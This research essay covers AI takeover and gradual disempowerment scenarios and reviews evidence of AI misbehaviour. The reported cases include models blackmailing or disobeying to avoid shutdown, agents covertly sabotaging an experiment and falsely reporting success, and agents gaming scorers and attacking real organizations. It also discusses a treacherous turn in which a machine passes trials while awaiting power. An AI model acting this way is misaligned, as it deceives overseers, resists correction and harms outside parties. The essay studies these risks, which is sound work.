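Agreements between countries face the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race into unsafe uses of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. They exclude military AI from this argument, and it would not apply to a takeover either, since the harm would cross borders. The research organization RAND suggests that skill in managing AI risks may become critical to success in national competition.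 Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason for caution. But fear for survival can also be used to justify racing ahead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use talk of an arms race, and even of existential risk, as a pretext for discarding established safety thresholds.

Small accidents could change developers' incentives without any agreement between them. If a frightening accident made both developers more than double their estimates of the risks, each would pause even if the other did not. Regulators reacted in a comparable way to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. They introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that interrupt it.

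### Precautions that must work the first time

Pinker's accident statistics show a great improvement in safety, but engineers and governments achieved it by learning from deaths over many decades. They could study one boiler explosion before designing the next boiler. Humanity could not learn from its own extinction, so precautions against that would have to work the first time.

Large reductions in risk would still be valuable. A hypothetical risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. Cutting the annual risk by 95% would lower that total to about 5%. People could reasonably call that a triumph, though many would still consider 5% too high.

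Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in defences outside the AI system, such as stronger computer security and financial controls, than in making the system harmless. These defences would protect against both criminals and misaligned machines. Several layers can be very effective if they fail independently. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time would then all fail together once in a thousand times. But if one weakness lets a machine through all three, they fail together 10% of the time, and a machine trying to get through would search for such a weakness.

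### A visible revolt and a hidden danger

The precaution argument is strongest against the kind of robot revolt shown in films. If robots began attacking people, everyone would notice. Governments would have the legal power and public support to intervene, and the same machines would endanger rival companies. A revolt that began while the machines were still weak would also give people a chance to learn how to stop them.

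Most of these advantages disappear if the danger is hidden. If a misaligned machine causes no accidents, nobody has grounds to sue and developers have no reason to raise their estimates of the risk. Giving a system more responsibility as it proves itself could even increase the danger, since a machine that behaved well while waiting for its chance would pass every trial and receive more power after each one.

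Some dangers are easy to see but hard to trace to a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. People can usually connect a transport accident to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. An article in the security publication Lawfare describes a similar problem with structural risks, such as AI making nuclear deterrence less stable. These risks need not involve an accident or deliberate misuse, so there may be no defective product to recall or culprit to punish.

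Shah's 90% estimate did not cover gradual disempowerment, which he told AI Impacts was "totally possible" even if no machine ever deceived anyone. Each person who hands over a task may benefit, and doing so need not put anyone's life in immediate danger.

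## The view that control is more likely to be lost gradually

Butler's fictional author feared that machines would gain control in steps too small to notice. Some researchers now think a gradual loss of control to AI is more likely than a sudden revolt, and others think it deserves as much attention. In their accounts, people hand work and decisions to AI because each handover is useful, and later find that they cannot take control back. The researchers disagree about whether this would end in a collapse, a seizure of power or a prosperous society in which people no longer have a say.

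### Many small disruptions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

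Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can survive any shock smaller than its reserves, which start at 100. Each disruption uses up 10, and the society rebuilds 8 before the next one. After 30 disruptions its reserves are down to 40, so it can no longer survive a shock of 50. The decline is faster if earlier disruptions make it harder to recover from later ones. If a society that has lost trust in its news and government rebuilds only 5 each time, its reserves fall to 50 after ten disruptions.

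Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected appliances are everywhere. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance is common in democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

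Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already destabilized, and the crash leads to riots. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

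The scenario requires neither a superintelligence nor a power-seeking machine. Its weakest step is the last, from severe collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

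### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, whether or not they care about them.

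AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work, there will be fewer jobs to move to. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so it is under pressure to let AI decide. People who expect a machine to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the change.

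Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. As an invented example, suppose people receive 90 of the 100 units of income in an economy. AI then expands the economy to 1,000 units, of which people receive 180. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%, and most production no longer serves them. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might be happy with it. But if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, people's doubled income will buy only 40% as much of either as before. Absolute disempowerment begins when people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy has grown.

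Culture has also depended on people, so an idea that badly harms the communities that adopt it tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems come to write, select and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 but did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

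The effect on the state is easiest to see in taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 units in tax, 80 from people and 20 from AI companies. It spends 30 on schools and hospitals. Without them, people would earn less and their taxes would fall by half. Cutting this spending would save 30 but lose 40, so even a government that cared only about money would keep it. Now suppose that AI companies pay 180 and people pay only 20. The same cut would save 30 and lose 10. The financial reason to look after people disappears once their taxes fall below 60, even if nobody in the government has become crueller.

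Voters could still punish such a government, and the soldiers, police officers and officials it depends on could refuse orders. A government that automated those jobs would have less to fear from a mutiny, and might be able to predict protests and break them up before they grew. It could keep holding elections while taking less notice of what voters wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the same comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. The comparison is therefore stronger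 evidence that people would lose political power than that they would lose income. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Timing may matter for AI too, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can spread damage, even though the state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, and then use the weaker rules to make more profit. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people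 will be able to buy food, but they will rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, published an early version of this argument in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*. He worried that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages win votes for a candidate, but no quick test can show whether electing her will lead to the kind of society voters want. He thought things would probably not go wrong through a powerful, malicious machine taking its creators by surprise.

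At first, improving the measure also advances the real aim. A police force that reduces reported crime usually reduces crime. But as the methods for improving the figures become more powerful, it may be easier to hide failures and suppress complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they were succeeding. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Eventually, choosing measures would become too complicated to do without AI, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He expected people to keep getting richer for a while and to disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

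The second half of the post describes humanity going out "with a bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake and, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, behave well only while that helps them. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems might fail at once, leaving people unable to recover. Control could also be lost quietly, with military leaders finding that nothing obeys their orders. Christiano feared that people would not respond until they had a clear warning, and that if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

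The researcher Carl Shulman commented that the post had misled readers into thinking its scenario involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that robots would take over soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. Shulman also doubted that a partial loss of control could last. He argued that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the manipulation, but if they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. On this view, the gradual loss of control might soon be followed by a forcible takeover. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

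### What social media suggests

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use social media to study how harm can build up without any clearly harmful event. A moderator might approve every post in somebody's feed, even though together the posts present only a narrow range of views. Feedback can also change what people do. In one study the paper cites, users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use by focusing on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents.

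AI assistants could make such feedback stronger. A feed mainly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a reply to the user's latest objection. It may also remember earlier conversations and advise the same user on work, relationships and shopping. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be reasonable, but over many weeks the replies might make it harder for that person to consider other explanations.

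The evidence for such effects in chatbots is limited. Li and colleagues cite one study in which three weeks of using a flattering chatbot changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. In another, researchers assigned people different types of chatbot and conversation for four weeks, and these differences had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Li and colleagues think these difficulties call for better studies, and they do not assume that AI will have the same effects as social media.

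Their examples mostly concern harm to individuals rather than humanity losing control, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how the two could be connected. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone. Those with assistants may win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Important economic and cultural work could then start to drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

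### Compared with a revolt

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. A revolt like the one in *The Terminator* would instead be deliberate and have one main culprit.

| | Revolt | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Need for consciousness | Usual in films, though an unconscious machine could do the same | None |
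| Need for hostility | Usual in films, though a conflicting goal is enough | None; every system may be doing what its owner asked |
| Warning signs | Deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown, if people catch it early | Plentiful but ambiguous, because many also look like progress |
| Who could stop it | The machine's operators at first, then governments and armies | Companies, voters and governments acting together |
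| Reversibility | People can recover if the revolt fails, but perhaps not if it succeeds | Easy at first and harder with each step, with no obvious last chance |

The most worrying feature of the gradual path is that a person or country acting alone can do little to stop it. An operator who finds a machine copying itself can switch it off. A manager who worries that society is relying too heavily on AI can keep her own department staffed by people, but her company will bear the cost and the wider trend will barely change. The same applies to a country that holds back alone, which Christiano expected to fall behind economically and militarily.

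Reversing the process would also become harder over time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a hypothetical future in which people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI system as a whole could stop them from taking the work back. People can become dependent on AI well before it is able to stop them. A hospital that has automated its diagnoses for twenty years may have no doctors left who can make them unaided, even if its software would shut down immediately when asked.

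### Whether people could keep control

Many people would object that humans will still own the machines and be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments can also redistribute the income from automation. This objection is strong as long as governments respond to voters, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that responsiveness to weaken.

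Ownership may not protect people from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Today's shareholders might similarly find that most new wealth goes to companies they do not own. But the aristocrats did not starve, and broad ownership of AI companies could at least delay absolute disempowerment.

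*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers whether trade and the law would protect people from an AI that did not care about them. In its model, arrangements that rely on the AI's self-interest last only while the value of its dependence on people, plus its losses from a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 20, the AI's dependence on them is worth 30 to it and it would lose 10 in a conflict. It gains by cooperating, since 40 is more than 20. If it stops needing people, it would lose only the 10 from a conflict, so it gains by taking their share. The model assumes that the AI wants what people have. It also implies that if laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage, people would remain better off than they were before AI.

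Well-aligned AI might prevent the problem by warning people about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people might deal with the problems as they emerge, and ranks this danger well below misalignment or an extreme concentration of power. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might manage their affairs better and even give them more effective control.

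Good advice would help, especially with the kind of manipulation Christiano describes. But it would not get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma in which each one profits by replacing its staff, although everyone suffers if they all do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its owner is not enough, though they suggest that AI delegates could represent ordinary people in negotiations. People could judge whether a handover would be good by trying one, provided they could still end it.

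The Czech researcher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck for limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects societies to split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out to it. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, for example, may cushion the loss of jobs better than the United States. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to keep it from being built.

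He is right that people are unlikely to watch passively. However, his criticism that the scenarios include no forces that slow the process is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries. Resistance may also fail. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order. Some of the soldiers who faced protesters in the 1810s might have sympathized with them, but later protesters might face machines. Slow change gives people time to organize, but their bargaining power may decline meanwhile, so early protests would probably achieve more.

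Critics may also find the end state too vague, since people already delegate much to doctors, accountants and elected officials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter definition, under which survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Patients who trust a surgeon are not disempowered in this sense, because they can choose another one and governments can change the rules of the profession. The definition still requires judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose count. Because many people already have little influence over the direction of civilization, any loss has to be measured against the influence people have today rather than against full control.

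### Signs that the process is under way

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP and, separately, AI's share. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision and how much popular content they produce. In politics, they suggest monitoring the complexity of new laws and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security.

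None of these figures would be enough evidence on its own. Labour's share of income could fall, for example, because people had chosen to work less and live on dividends. Stronger evidence would be a decline in government services and civil rights in the countries where taxes on people had become least important, but not in similar countries that still relied on those taxes. If states that relied mainly on AI revenue remained just as responsive to voters, the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* would look much weaker.

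In Christiano's version, official measures would improve while independent ones would not. For example, reported assaults might fall while hospitals treat as many stab wounds as before. The hospital figures would have to come from people or systems that gain nothing from making the police look good.

Reversibility is easier to test directly. A tax office could run for a week without its AI systems, or a city council could order a change to an automated service and see whether it took effect. If such exercises took longer or failed more often each year, people would be losing control, even if the services were getting better.

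## Do AI systems already act against the people who run them?

In staged tests in 2025, researchers checked whether language models obey when somebody wants to switch them off or replace them, and several did not. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that work through long tasks without step-by-step human guidance) attacked real organizations while developers and officials were testing the agents. Some experts regard this behavior as the start of a loss of control. Others think the software was handling contradictory instructions badly and people read motives into it.

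### Blackmail in a staged company

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known experiment from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave Claude access to fictional emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

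These rates come from a scenario that ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure, so they don't estimate how often a model would blackmail a real employer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study's own supplementary material describes the scenario this way.

Anthropic later investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it had spilled over from training in other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. The researchers now think the gap was mainly to blame. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on its original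 training text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits Boudry's view that the blackmail was role-play.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant resisted temptation, but the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well.

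Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. For some models, that good behavior may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

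### Refusing to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, tested shutdown more directly. They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that requesting the next problem would switch it off. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

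Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more interested in how the models responded to clearer instructions. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

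Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A machine that feared death would presumably have resisted more on hearing this.

Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining cases. The results do show a model putting an unfinished task ahead of an order to stop, as in the off-switch calculation, even though nobody had built in a wish to survive. He is right that they do not show that models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the models kept going because shutdown would have prevented them from finishing or because they gave more weight to the earlier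 of two conflicting instructions.

### From insecure code to hostile talk

In 2025 Jan Betley and his co-authors reported that models trained on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws went on to say, in other conversations, that AI should enslave humans. This is closer to the hostile machine of the films. Researchers call it emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour spreads well beyond what the training covered.

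In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow training was broad but varied from question to question. They could predict from a model's internal activity before that training which of its answers would be more or less aligned afterwards, so the training may partly bring out tendencies the model already has. They also tried different training schedules, but found no convincing one that taught the narrow task just as well with less damage elsewhere.

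Developers could therefore produce a hostile-sounding model by accident, without mistreating it or giving it a reason to rebel. But saying that AI should enslave people is different from trying to enslave them, and a model that says this in one conversation and gives sensible advice in the next lacks the stable goal that a takeover would require.

### Stories about hostile machines

Some of a model's tendencies might come from the many stories in which machines turn on people. If so, these stories could help bring about what they depict, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small language models from scratch on text that differed in what it said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed most material about AI, including fictional villains such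 as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented news articles, lectures, stories and other documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The invented documents made up about 1% of these two models' training text.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. They based some scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety and others on textbooks. The invented documents covered situations like those drawn from the articles and podcasts, but not those drawn from the textbooks.

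| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about badly behaved AI only moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance, which means picking the misaligned action half the time. They made no difference on the textbook scenarios. Examples of good behavior had a much larger effect, even in situations that the invented documents did not cover.

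The benefit survived the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be easier to correct in later training if the model has already learned it clearly.

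The experiment supports the general idea, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from science fiction. The filter removed factual discussion of AI along with the stories, so news reports and warnings from safety researchers may have contributed too. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and they chose between written answers instead of acting.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of an AI. They tested a remedy by training a model on documents about Anthropic's published principles for Claude and on new stories in which AI systems behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Both teams recommended that developers add good examples, and neither result suggests that people need to stop making films about dangerous AI.

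### What newer models do

Because the leading models had learned to pass the blackmail test, some of the same researchers looked for new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) set up a scenario in which an AI agent objects to its company's plan to alter another model, because the change might stop that model from saying it no longer consents. The project leader overrules the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly.

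Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly in one run. Ten other models never acted covertly in 200 runs combined, though most sometimes interfered openly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, interfered in 7 of 20 runs and told the team.

These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's covert sabotage is about 34% to 74%, and even a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers were searching for failures, and they refined this story partly by trying it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, a higher count than for any other model.

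In a second, better-controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always "no", because the other AI had refused on moral grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. When told that a "no" would help train future models to stop refusing, Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered "yes" 85.6% of the time. When told that a "yes" would have that effect instead, it answered "yes" 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Only the stated consequences had changed, so they must have affected the answers.

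A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's rate of false answers to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Some Claude models still gave false answers when the researchers gave them the option to decline. Other companies' models gave far fewer false answers in the original test, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude tends to care about.

In these cases Claude deceived its operator to protect behaviour it treated as morally right. That is closer to Hoel's worry about an AI acting on moral conviction than to a machine trying to save itself. Other models failed by obeying too readily. When a fictional company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in one.

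### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents caused real damage while OpenAI was testing their ability to solve cybersecurity problems. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that some 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ended on 13 July, but the Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July.

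The agents were trying to do well in the test. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, as Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* explains, and they began looking for ways around the rules. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how they tried to trick the automated scorer into accepting cheats, and how the attack on Hugging Face became part of their research into how the scorer worked. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the test's scope, but nearly all of those took part anyway. The agents also cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so the security exercise cannot fully explain their behavior.

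Some agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm, and one seems to have been persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. This behavior is unlike HAL's, but it fits Bostrom's point that software need not protect every copy of itself.

These accounts of the motive rely heavily on what the agents wrote. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit organization that tests advanced AI. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

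Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, though most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, that agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

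AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete their task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led them to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, but in others they broke the limits even though they had what they needed. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. It cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this sort of thing "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), a comparison that does not imply malice.

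OpenAI disclosed a stranger case on 18 November. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that, during a training run in October, OpenAI asked an internal research model to write a document about health and fitness. Partway through, the agent replaced its record of the work with a summary, a routine way to save space. The summary was accurate, but the agent then went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It ended up writing scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address, for no purpose that anyone has identified. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions.

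Counts of such incidents depend on what people include. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The previous peak was slightly lower, at 10.5 a day in March, but by August more people were using agents and the July attack had made incidents newsworthy.

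### Early loss of control, or chimpanzees again

Russell told the Hindustan Times summit that significant losses of control were already happening, citing the OpenAI agents that took over much of the company's computing infrastructure. Christiano and Wiblin, who published Christiano's November 2026 lectures, say the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It fell short of one mainly because the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano blames training that rewards high scores, which he says produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Punishing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

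Of the two missing steps, wanting to rule the world is the larger. Many of the July agents tried to hide what they were doing, so treating the people who might stop them as obstacles would not have been a big change. But an agent whose goal is a good score on one test has no obvious reason to continue once it has the score, unless training has made it seek high scores more generally. Christiano told BetaKit that the incidents so far had caused "very small-scale harms", but that more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible harm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

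Summerfield and colleagues had warned a year earlier against reading too much into such behaviour. They compared research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she combined words as humans do. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and funding for the field collapsed.

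Summerfield and colleagues argue that many claims about AI scheming rely on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory behind them is weak, and that researchers describe the results in exaggerated terms. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and lied to him about being blind, but they seldom add that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model told both to finish its maths problems and to shut down has simply received contradictory orders. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

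They thought that scheming was possible and wanted stronger evidence because they took the risk seriously. They accepted, for instance, that o3 had really tried to cheat at chess, since it attempted to alter the board in 74% of games.

Some later evidence meets their standards better. In the experiment on false judgments, the researchers changed only one condition. AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues worked, reported how many runs went wrong and how many did not. It also wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The objection to contrived stories is weaker when the target is a real company, although the agents were still in tests that people had set up badly.

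Their complaint about language still applies. In September OpenAI published its first six reports on misbehaving agents, and according to one headline, an agent had removed the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The phrase sounds like something from Čapek's robots, but language models are trained on a great deal of writing about rebellious robots, so they can produce such phrases without resenting anyone.

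### Whether developers can train it away

The incidents are less alarming if developers can reliably remove such behaviour when they find it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI systems designed further training to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a test the systems had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had one attempt and up to eight hours.

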